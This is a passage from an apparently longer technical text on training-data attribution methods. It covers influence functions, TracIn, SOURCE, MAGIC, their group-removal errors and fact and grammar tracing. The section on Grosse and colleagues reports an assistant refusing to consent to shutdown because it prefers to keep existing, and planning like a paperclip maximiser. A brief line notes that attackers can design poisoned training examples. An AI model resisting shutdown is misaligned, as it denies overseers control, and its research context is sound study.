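Comparing attribution methods with one another can't replace comparing them with retraining. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. The methods relied on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. Rankings from methods of the same type agreed moderately, while rankings from different types agreed little, and the level of agreement depended on the task. The methods evidently measure different things, and agreement within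 a type may only reflect shared assumptions.

In experiments on grammatical patterns and facts, Sindlinger and colleagues found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact in question.

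## Influence of groups of examples and of whole training runs

Researchers often predict the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up the influence estimates for each example. Because gradients add, this sum equals the formula's estimate for the whole group. The real effects may not add up, because examples in a group can substitute for one another.

### Two identical examples

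Suppose a model has one parameter θ and is trained on two copies of the same example, each with loss ½(θ − 1)². A penalty of ½(0.1)θ² pulls θ towards zero. Training minimises the sum of all three terms, which gives θ = 2/2.1, or about 0.952.

The total curvature is 2.1, and the gradient of each example's loss is θ − 1, or about −0.048. The formula therefore predicts that removing one copy will lower θ by 0.048/2.1 ≈ 0.023, and that removing both will lower it by 0.045. But when both copies are gone, only the penalty remains, so θ actually falls by 0.952 to zero, which is 21 times the predicted drop.

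Exact leave-one-out retraining would hardly be more accurate. With one copy left, θ is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909, so removing either copy lowers it by only 0.043, and the two effects add up to 0.087. Each copy seems dispensable because the other is still there. Adding data produces the opposite error. The first copy raises θ by 0.909 and the second by only 0.043, so doubling the first copy's effect would greatly overestimate the effect of adding both.

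### Groups of similar examples

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how inaccurate the summed estimates are on real data. They trained regularised logistic regressions on five datasets, including spam emails, handwritten digits and hospital records. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and compared these estimates with the results of retraining.

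Most of the groups consisted of similar examples, chosen to try to make the estimates fail. Some groups shared values of a feature, some were clustered by their features or gradients, and some came from a single class. Others contained the examples with the most positive or most negative influence on a test example. Only one of the seven kinds of group was a random sample of the whole dataset.

The estimates still ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but Koh and colleagues found that their absolute and relative errors could be large. The estimates were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. For those groups, the loss flattens as the prediction improves, as in the three-point fit, and this counteracts the underestimate.

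They showed that when k identical copies are removed, the summed estimate must be divided by 1 − kh to correct it, where h is the leverage of one copy. In the example above, k is 2 and h is 1/2.1, so the estimate is too small by a factor of 21. This factor can be at most 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest curvature of the summed training loss and λ is the strength of the penalty. The example reaches this limit, since 1 + 2/0.1 = 21.

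The correction is large when few similar examples remain after the removal, so it can differ greatly between groups and change their ranking. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets on which the estimates did not correlate with the actual effects, or even had the opposite sign. They could not explain why the estimates are so much better on real datasets. The good rankings were therefore only observed for logistic regression on the real datasets tested, and they are not guaranteed elsewhere.

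Rankings alone can still be useful. Koh and colleagues also estimated the effect of each crowdworker's examples in MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the real effects, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict their estimated influence. Removing all 35,000 examples by the most prolific worker and retraining the model made its overall test performance worse.

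### Second-order corrections

The formula keeps only the first power of the change in weight. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added the second. Suppose a group makes up a fraction p of the training set. Multiply the weight of its examples by 1 + ε and adjust the other weights so that the total stays the same. Setting ε = −1 then removes the group. The trained parameters can be written as

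θ̂ + εθ₁ + ε²θ₂ + …

where θ₁ is the usual group influence on the parameters divided by 1 − p, and

θ₂ = p/(1 − p) · (I − H⁻¹H_U) θ₁.

Here I is the identity matrix, H is the average Hessian over all the examples and H_U is the average Hessian over the group. With ε = −1, the predicted change is −θ₁ + θ₂. If the group contributes more than its share of the curvature, θ₂ makes the predicted change larger. θ₂ also includes products of each member's curvature with the other members' gradients, which a sum of separate scores cannot include.

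In the three-point line fit, removing the point (3, 6) lowers the slope by 0.643. The plain estimate of this drop is 0.230. Dividing by 1 − p raises it to 0.344, and the second-order term brings it to 0.504. The correction can't be applied to the pair of duplicates, because p = 1 there and the formula divides by zero.

Basu, You and Feizi tested the correction on logistic regression with groups of 1.6% to 60% of the data. It made little difference for small random groups, because removing them barely changed the model. When they removed more than 36% of the handwritten digits at random, the correction almost always improved the correlation with retraining by over 40%. For groups drawn from a single class, it improved the correlation by at least 15% at every size. But in a network with two hidden layers, the estimates did not correlate significantly with the real effects, with or without the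 correction.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, kept the estimated parameter shift and corrected the other approximation, which treats the query's loss as linear. They add ½ΔᵀH_qΔ to the linear estimate, where Δ is the summed shift and H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss. This term contains a product for every pair of examples in the group. The product is positive for pairs that shift the model in similar directions, so when they choose data to add, examples that duplicate earlier choices count for less.

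On six combinations of dataset and model, including a ResNet-9 image network, their estimates followed the results of retraining much better than plain sums did. When used to choose instruction-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, the method did best on five of seven tasks. But any error in Δ carries over to its estimates. For a query with the same loss as the two duplicates, the method predicts that removing both will raise the loss by 0.003, but the true rise is 0.499.

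### Following an example through training

All of these estimates start from the final parameters. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which instead estimates an example's effect during training. One step of gradient descent on an example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on the query q by −η∇L(q)ᵀ∇L(z). TracIn adds up these changes over the steps that used z.

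In practice, researchers add them up over a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

TracIn(z, q) = −Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(q, θₖ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₖ).

As before, a negative score means that the example helped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only selected checkpoints can make the estimates less accurate. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, one advantage of using checkpoints is that two identical examples always get the same score. If TracIn follows the actual training steps, identical examples almost certainly get different scores, because training used them at different times.

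TracIn counts the parameter shift from each training step in full, without accounting for how later steps change it. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the loss has a curvature of 1 in some direction. Each later step multiplies a shift in that direction by 0.9, so only about 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, 99.5% remains after the same number of steps.

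Unrolled differentiation takes the later steps into account by applying the chain rule to every update. If step k used z in a batch of B examples, its contribution to the derivative of the final parameters is

−(ηₖ/B) J_{T−1} ⋯ J_{k+1} ∇L(z, θₖ), with Jₜ = I − ηₜHₜ,

where T is the number of steps and Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch at step t. Multiplying the total by the query's gradient gives the influence on its loss. This does not require training to reach a minimum, and it depends on when the example appeared. But a direct calculation needs the parameters from every step.

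### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that no one had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. It also assumes that the gradients and Hessians at different steps are statistically independent. Under these approximations, the long product of matrices in unrolling has a simple form.

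Consider a segment of K steps with learning rate η, and a direction with curvature σ. The repeated small pushes from the example add up to its average gradient multiplied by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ.

This is close to 1/σ in steep directions, as in the influence formula. It is close to ηK in flat directions, because the parameters haven't had time to move any further. The damped inverse 1/(σ + λ) behaves almost the same way if λ = 1/(ηK). For example, λ is 0.1 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps. Damping, described earlier as a numerical fix, can therefore represent the limited length of training. An ordinary damped influence score is roughly what SOURCE gives with a single segment.

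Each later segment multiplies the shift by e^(−ηKσ), so the shift shrinks in high-curvature directions and persists in flat ones. SOURCE calculates these factors with EK-FAC. It needs as much compute as one EK-FAC influence calculation per checkpoint, and the experiments usually used six checkpoints. Averaging the parameters within each segment reduces this to one calculation per segment, usually three in total.

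### MAGIC: the exact derivative

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the derivative through training without these approximations. They fix the initial parameters, the batch order and every other random choice, so the final model depends only on the weights given to the training examples. The program then works backwards through training from the query's loss. At each step it reloads the parameters and the optimiser's state, calculates how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the loss, and passes the derivative back to the preceding training step.

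Storing every state would take too much space, so the program saves a few and recomputes the others. For a run of T steps, it keeps about log T states at a time and runs about T + T log T training steps. A run of 30,000 steps would need roughly 15 stored states. In practice, one query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single query, this can be far less than EK-FAC needs, but the total grows with each query. Fifty queries take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs, which is enough to measure the effects of many removals directly.

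MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, so that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom often fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the scores then omit all the data from those steps. Attackers can also use derivatives through training to design poisoned examples.

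| Method | Main assumption | Storage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Final parameters are near a minimum | Final parameters and curvature factors | One curvature fit, then training gradients for each batch of queries |
| TracIn with checkpoints | Later steps do not alter an example's effect | A few checkpoints | Training gradients at each checkpoint |
| SOURCE | Average gradients and curvature are constant within a segment | A few checkpoints and their curvature factors | EK-FAC's cost times the number of checkpoints or segments |
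| MAGIC | Training is smooth and its random choices are fixed | About log T training states at a time | Three to five training runs per query |

### What the linear datamodeling score rewards

The usual test of all these methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares summed attribution scores with the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. To reduce the noise in those results, Bae and colleagues averaged the outputs of 5 to 100 models trained on each subset with different random seeds. They used 100 subsets, so a single test could take 10,000 training runs.

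With half the data in each subset and one training run per method, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions on every task. With scores averaged over ten runs, it still did best on every task except the CIFAR-10 photographs. Its advantage was larger for models trained for only three passes over noisy data. TracIn also beat influence functions on these models, although it did worse on the fully trained ones. We would expect these results if the main problem with influence functions is that they assume training has finished.

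Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, while the other methods' predictions had to be rescaled.

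The two sets of results measure different things. Bae and colleagues averaged over seeds, so a method scores well if it predicts what a new training run would do on average. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the seed fixed, which removes the noise but tests only whether a method predicts how one particular run would have gone. A method that doesn't use the order of the batches is at a disadvantage in that test.

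The LDS also barely tests predictions about groups of similar examples. If we remove a random 1% of a large dataset, we remove both copies of a duplicated example only about once in 10,000 subsets. MAGIC's accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data, because even an exact derivative gives only a straight-line prediction. For the two duplicates at the start, MAGIC would give the same estimate of 0.045 if the model were fully trained.

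### Where the errors come from

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues measured the errors of methods that follow training step by step. They removed one example from one update, reran the rest of training unchanged and compared the result with the estimate. They divided the error into three parts: mismatches between the formula and the actual training procedure, the straight-line approximation, and computing effects such as rounding, which contributed little.

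The biggest mismatch was the optimiser. Most formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train modern models with AdamW, which uses running averages of past gradients and of their squares to scale each parameter's step. Removing an example also changes these averages, which affects later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes this effect. The table shows the rank correlations with the true effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

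| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

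Using the correct optimiser improved the estimates in every case, but at high learning rates they could still be nearly useless. Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. Each training step adds error, more at higher learning rates, and the errors accumulate until training ends. Estimates were therefore least accurate for examples used early in training and almost perfect for those used in the last few steps.

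Developers who use the scores to choose training data therefore face a trade-off, because looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. On the digits, looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

### When exact derivatives fail over a long run

Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, but Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues found in *MathaMAGICal* (2026) that it also breaks down over long runs. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then tested them on problems that require adding and then multiplying. The training data included both operations but never in that order.

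For a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative through all 30,518 training steps grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as the program worked backwards. Over the whole run, that amounts to a factor of at least 10⁵², far beyond the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent, and almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the derivative kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

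Shorter windows worked much better. On a 152-million-parameter model, scores were calculated only for the 100 steps after each of four checkpoints. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. A dot product of gradients at one checkpoint had an LDS close to zero.

Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the new rankings of individual blocks of text correlated at most 0.09 with the original rankings. Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked examples, which show each step of a calculation, were more than twice as common in both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall.

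When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples and trained the model for another eight passes over the data, it solved none of the 200 test problems. After random removals of the same size, it solved 148. Summing the worked examples' scores would suggest that the group hardly mattered, because the positive and negative scores largely cancelled out and averaged near zero. The two measurements are not directly comparable, because the removal lasted longer than the window used for scoring and the worked examples had the same format as the test. Still, they show that a sum of short-term effects can badly mispredict the effect of removing an entire kind of data.

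### Early examples and later stages of training

Scores computed only at the end of training can also miss the influence of examples learned early. A model may learn an example in the first few hundred steps and fit it almost perfectly by the end. The example's final gradient is then close to zero, and so is its influence score, even if it changed the course of training. Two copies of the same text get the same score even if one appeared in the first batch and the other in the last. The PBRF shares this limitation because it is defined around the final parameters. Some researchers unroll only the last pass over the data to save memory, which leaves out any effect an example had in earlier passes.

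The order of the training data matters most when training has separate stages, such as pretraining and fine-tuning. Standard influence functions cannot separate these stages. Pooling the two datasets means assuming that the final model is at a minimum of the loss for both, but fine-tuning may have made it forget part of the pretraining data.

SOURCE treats pretraining and fine-tuning as separate segments. It estimates how a pretraining example shifted the parameters by the end of pretraining, then multiplies the shift in each direction by e^(−ηKσ) to find what remains after fine-tuning. Here η is the learning rate, K is the number of fine-tuning steps, and σ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss in that direction. If fine-tuning takes 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, so that ηK = 1, then 99% of the shift remains in a direction with a curvature of 0.01, but less than 1% remains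 where the curvature is 5.

The multi-stage method of Bao and colleagues replaces the fine-tuning steps with a penalty on the distance from the pretrained parameters. If the penalty has strength λ, a fraction λ/(σ + λ) of the shift remains in a direction with curvature σ. With λ = 1, this fraction is also 99% for a curvature of 0.01, but 17% for a curvature of 5. The two methods therefore give similar results in flat directions but can differ considerably in steep ones.

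Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on networks trained in two stages. In one experiment, the first stage used digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and the second used digits rotated by 30 degrees. SOURCE predicted how removing first-stage images would affect the final model's predictions on digits rotated by 30 degrees better than methods that pooled the stages. It also did better when the first stage used photographs, cartoons and sketches and the second used paintings.

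Pretraining can also affect how quickly a model learns later. Lee and colleagues compared two of their 86-million-parameter models, one pretrained on code and the other on web text. Neither pretraining set contained any arithmetic, and both models then had the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The code model solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the web-text model solved 26. Influence scores for short windows within the arithmetic stage had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) above 0.99 for both models. Because those windows began after pretraining, the influence scores could not be used to trace the difference to any of the code.

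## Which training documents matter to language models

Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and we want to know which training documents are responsible. A document may resemble the query, it may have a large influence score for the query, or removing it and retraining may change the model's answer. These three properties are easy to confuse, but none of them implies the others. If 10,000 pages state that Paris is the capital of France, all of them resemble the query, but the model would almost certainly still answer "Paris" after retraining with any one of them removed.

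Text similarity and influence scores often pick out different documents. Schoenegger and Roth found that rankings based on gradients barely correlated with rankings based on text embeddings, which measure similarity of meaning. Keyword search often matched documents only because they shared a prompt template. Gradients sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date, although the topics are unrelated. Schoenegger and Roth did not remove documents and retrain, so their comparison can't show which documents caused the models' behaviour.

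### Models of up to 52 billion parameters

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues published the first detailed study of influence in large language models. Each query was a prompt with a completion. The completions included simple facts, famous quotations, computer code and replies from an early AI assistant.

A few training sequences had far more influence than the rest. For most queries, the top 500 scores out of more than 5 million followed a power law, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For some queries, the fitted curve had an infinite standard deviation, so a longer search could well find a sequence far more influential than any already found. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total helpful influence, depending on the query.

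Even so, no single training sequence explained a typical completion. On the scale Grosse and colleagues used, a score of 0.1 means that one more copy of the sequence would add 0.1 to the completion's log-probability, which raises its probability by about 10.5%. Larger scores were rare, and none reached 1 for the eight queries they plotted. If a reply has 50 words and the model gives each a probability of one third, the reply's log-probability is about −55, so a sequence that adds 0.1 accounts for very little of it. They concluded that the model had learned to produce such completions from many sequences together.

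They also checked that influence scores can detect copying. For six famous passages, including part of the Gettysburg Address, the most influential sequences always contained the passage itself. They found no clear case of copying in the assistant's ordinary replies.

In the best-known result, a user asks the assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refuses, saying it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential training sequences all shared short strings of words with this reply but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies that "had grown accustomed to existing under their own authority". Another said that an Israeli government had "no right to continue existing".

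In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential training sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks its crew why they cannot stay. The next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Both are about the wish to survive, though they share few words with the query.

Other queries showed the same trend. When the assistant planned how to make paperclips "like a superintelligent goal-directed agent", one of the most influential sequences for the smallest model was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. For the largest model, the most influential sequences were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI. Influence across languages also grew with model size. In the smallest model, English sequences that were influential for an English query had almost no influence on its translations.

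Influence was spread roughly evenly over the layers on average, but the distribution depended on the query. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation. When Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only for the middle layers, they usually got the most abstract matches. One query consisted of the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion "the Consumer Price Index". The most influential training sequences for the lower and upper layers contained the completion phrase, while the most influential sequence for the middle layers discussed other economic indicators without mentioning it.

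Grosse and colleagues took the shutdown and paperclip results as evidence that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions in its training data, not planning. This is plausible, but it rests on reading the highest-ranked text. They also left out sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, though they did not know whether such scores were errors. The examples they presented may therefore look more sensible than the raw rankings. The assistant's replies also came from a larger, fine-tuned model, while the scores were computed on smaller pretrained models. The scores show what made the replies more likely in those smaller models, so they don't explain why the assistant produced them.

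Later work supports part of this picture. Sindlinger and colleagues studied models more than a hundred times smaller than the largest of these. They found that for pronouns such as "himself", influence functions picked out more sentences with related structures as the model and its training data grew. The main change since 2023 is that researchers now test influence scores by removing text from the training data and retraining. These tests use much smaller models, so they do not directly check the contrast between the models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters.

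### When the phrases come in the wrong order

Grosse and colleagues noticed that the most influential training sequences for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mentioned the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they invented facts no model could have learned, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". They calculated how much various made-up training sentences would influence the model's prediction of the name.

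Rewording the sentence made little difference to its influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence dropped sharply. Deleting the words about the presidency did not change the remaining influence, so it came from the name alone. By this measure, the model would learn nothing about who was president from the reversed sentence.

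Translation showed the same effect. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, reversing the languages in the top sequences usually cut their influence to a tenth or less. The drop was smaller in one example, from 0.116 to 0.030, where the Mandarin text alone had an influence of 0.020.

Grosse and colleagues suggested that the order matters because different layers of a language model do different jobs. The lower layers begin processing the words the model has already read, and the upper layers predict the next word. Training mostly changes how the lower layers represent "Zorald Pfaff" when the name comes first, but changes how the upper layers predict it when it comes last. The layers have separate parameters, so learning to represent the name does not automatically teach the model to predict it, or vice versa.

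The experiment measured influence scores, not the results of training on the made-up sentences. The scores describe small changes around the final parameters, and Grosse and colleagues noted that a model might still learn to connect the two orders in ways the scores don't capture.

### Searching for the source of a fact

Facts seem to offer an easy test of attribution, because we can check whether a document contains them. If a model correctly names Warsaw as the capital of Poland, an attribution method should perhaps rank sentences with this fact above the rest. Researchers call this task fact tracing.

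The usual baseline is BM25, a keyword search formula similar to TF-IDF that also adjusts for document length. It uses no information about the model, but according to Sindlinger and colleagues, it has repeatedly beaten methods that do. In 2022, Akyurek and colleagues fine-tuned the language model mT5 on facts it did not already know, and BM25 found the sources better than TracIn or a search with text embeddings. Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar, found that BM25 also beat their own method at retrieving text that states a fact. Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and documents supporting the fact in question appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

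These tests score documents by their content, which favours keyword search because a sentence that states a fact usually shares names with the query. A low score shows that influence is a poor way to find a citation for a fact, but the highly ranked documents may still have affected the model.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) instead judged documents by their effect on the model. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text and had it write 25 sentences. For each sentence, they trained the model for one more step on a method's top-ranked passages, then measured how much the sentence's probability changed. BM25's top passage changed it by 159% on average, compared with 3.9% for TrackStar's and 1.6% for a random one. With 20 passages, the changes were 68% for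 BM25, 10% for TrackStar and 9% for random passages.

This result is harder for defenders of influence methods to dismiss, because keyword search also did better on a measure of effect. But the measure counts changes in either direction, and Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of TrackStar's curvature estimate that depends on the queries. An extra training step on a passage with the same words would also make a sentence more likely, even if the model had learned it from somewhere else. They removed the top passages and retrained for only four sentences, which came from another model, trained on literary texts. In that test, removing the passages found by their own method did more damage than removing those chosen by BM25 or TrackStar.

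### How a document can help without stating the answer

To complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a model has to predict a city, connect France with Paris and rank Paris above other cities. A training document can help with one of these without the others. "The capital of Peru is Lima" helps the model predict a city after "The capital of France is". "Paris was cold that winter" makes "Paris" slightly more likely in general, even though it never mentions France. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 20%, raising its logit by 0.1 increases this to 21.6%.

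A document can also state the answer, such as "Paris", and still have almost no influence, because a trained model that already predicts that answer with near certainty has little left to learn from the document.

A training document may help a model reason by explaining a method. For example, a page on finding the slope of a line through two points can help a model answer a question about two different points. The page doesn't contain the answer, so searching the training data for that number would miss it. Ruis and colleagues present this idea in their 2025 paper, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

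A highly ranked document that does not state the answer may be a real but indirect source, or its score may be wrong. Researchers often can't tell which by reading the document, but they can find out by retraining the model without it.

### Removing the text first

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test in which they knew what text an attribution method should find. They removed the training sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical pattern. They then trained two models from the same starting weights, one on the full corpus and the other on the remaining text, and kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these queries, they checked whether influence scores for the first model ranked the removed sentences highly.

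They tested four grammatical patterns, each with pairs of correct and incorrect sentences:

- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Words such as "anymore" that need a negation or a question: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- Word order in questions: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
- Reflexive pronouns: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".

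The training sets had between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and the models had 125 million or 356 million parameters. To limit the computation, Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million sentences. They ranked each by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, which cancels out general effects such as a shared topic. Precision is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that came from the removed text.

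The table shows the results for the largest training set. The accuracy columns give the share of pairs in which the model preferred the correct sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Pattern | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy after removal | Precision, K-FAC | Precision, TrackStar | Precision, gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 85.5% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
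| "Anymore" and similar words | 86.0% | 54.0% | 50.9% | 45.2% | 34.5% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50.4% | 15.4% | 37.1% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30.3% | 20.1% | 11.9% |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns. TrackStar came second on three, but on word order in questions it did worse than gradient similarity, which ignores curvature. Many of K-FAC's other top results were still related to the pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", for example, a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could be useful evidence.

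Some apparent mistakes may come from the filters that Sindlinger and colleagues used to find the patterns. In a check by hand, only 62% of the sentences that the question filter selected were correct, and it found only 62% of the real cases. The filter for "there" missed 22% of cases, which may be one reason why removing that pattern did so little damage.

BM25 found the removed sentences for reflexive pronouns with 100% precision, but this test was easy. Sindlinger and colleagues had removed every sentence containing one of the pronouns, and the correct and incorrect versions of a query differ only in the pronoun, so a search for "himself" was almost certain to find removed sentences. BM25 roughly matched K-FAC on word order in questions and did worse on the other two patterns.

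K-FAC also relied heavily on shared words. Of the removed sentences it found, 79% to 99% contained the same key word as the query, depending on the pattern. For "anymore" and for reflexive pronouns, it also needed the incorrect version of the query for comparison. Its precision was much lower without that version, which someone investigating a real model's output usually doesn't have.

The smallest models give another reason not to treat high precision as proof of cause. With 68 million tokens, removing the reflexive pronouns led the model to fail on 276 pairs it had previously got right and succeed on 312 it had got wrong, so the losses look like chance differences between training runs. Yet precision for this pattern was higher with small training sets than with 5.6 billion tokens. The scores picked out sentences containing the pattern even when there was little sign that the model had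 learned it from them.

### Why facts were harder

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the same test on facts. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three phrasings. They limited the test to facts whose two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For each learned fact, they removed every sentence containing both names and, unless a name was very common, every sentence containing only one.

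Even this did not remove most of the knowledge. A model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia knew 20.5% of 3,221 facts, and a model trained without the removed sentences still knew 17.3%. It lost 261 facts but gained 158. Some gains occurred because the removal also took out wrong answers. If the training data no longer mention Warsaw, for example, the model can no longer wrongly pick it as the capital of the Czech Republic. The number of gains suggests that some of the 261 losses were also side effects or chance, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one random seed.

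For the lost facts, at most 26% of the top ten sentences contained both names. The figure was 35% for a model trained on a more general corpus, but that test covered only 52 facts. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC in both tests.

In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. Others contained a phrase such as "capital of" with the wrong country or no country. Documents like these can make an answer more likely without stating it. But an influence score can't show that a model learned a fact this way, and removing the sentences with one name together with those with both doesn't separate their effects.

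BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts here, and much of the difference from the earlier results comes from how Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels out "Paris", so BM25 searches only for "France". BM25 did much better when they used only the correct sentence, so the experiment does not overturn the finding that keyword search is good at locating stated facts.

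### Sentences that teach grammar indirectly

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues would have counted as misses. Earlier research had shown that language models can learn a grammatical pattern without direct examples of it in the training data. Dai and colleagues used influence to find which other sentences the models learn it from.

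They studied 15 patterns in English, using five small models with 67 million parameters, each trained on the same 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. As the query, they used several hundred pairs of correct and incorrect sentences for each pattern. Let m be the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. Their loss for a pair was

−log σ(m),

where σ is the logistic function. A pair that the model gets wrong, or only just gets right, has a larger gradient and counts for more. They calculated influence with EK-FAC and divided each score by the square root of the size of the sentence's self-influence, so that a few unusual sentences would not dominate.

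They then set aside all direct examples of the pattern and removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. They retrained the model from the same starting weights and tested it on pairs they had not used for scoring. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 patterns and all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another pattern's evidence lowered it by only 0.3.

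Shared vocabulary does not explain the result. Dai and colleagues also removed the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest, and this did less damage than removing those chosen by influence. The influential sentences had only slightly more words in common with the queries than random sentences did, but they met the pattern's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random sentences' rate. In fact-tracing experiments, BM25 was better at finding text that stated the answer, but here influence was better at finding text whose removal changed the model.

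For the five patterns that had enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of them also did less damage than removing the influential indirect ones. This does not mean that indirect evidence is generally more useful, because Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones by influence, and many direct examples remained in the corpus.

Whether a sentence counts as direct or indirect evidence also depends on how narrowly the pattern is defined. One study classified "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" as indirect because its definition required a relative clause inside the subject, as in "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". Sindlinger and colleagues, who removed every sentence with a reflexive pronoun, would have counted the ESPN sentence as direct.

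Some of the largest drops occurred on patterns the models had barely learned. On one, the original models scored 31%, which is worse than guessing. But the method also revealed a weakness that ordinary testing would have missed. The models scored 82% on sentences in which "only" permits a word such as "ever", and removing the influential sentences from the training data lowered this score by 42 points more than removing random sentences did.

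Dai and colleagues trained 270 models for this validation, using about 5,700 GPU hours. Their experiment is strong evidence that influence can find groups of sentences that matter, but it does not show that any one sentence's score is accurate or that the scores predict the size of the drop. The queries and the test pairs also came from the same templates, so some of the damage may be specific to sentences of that form.

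### Influence on a concept

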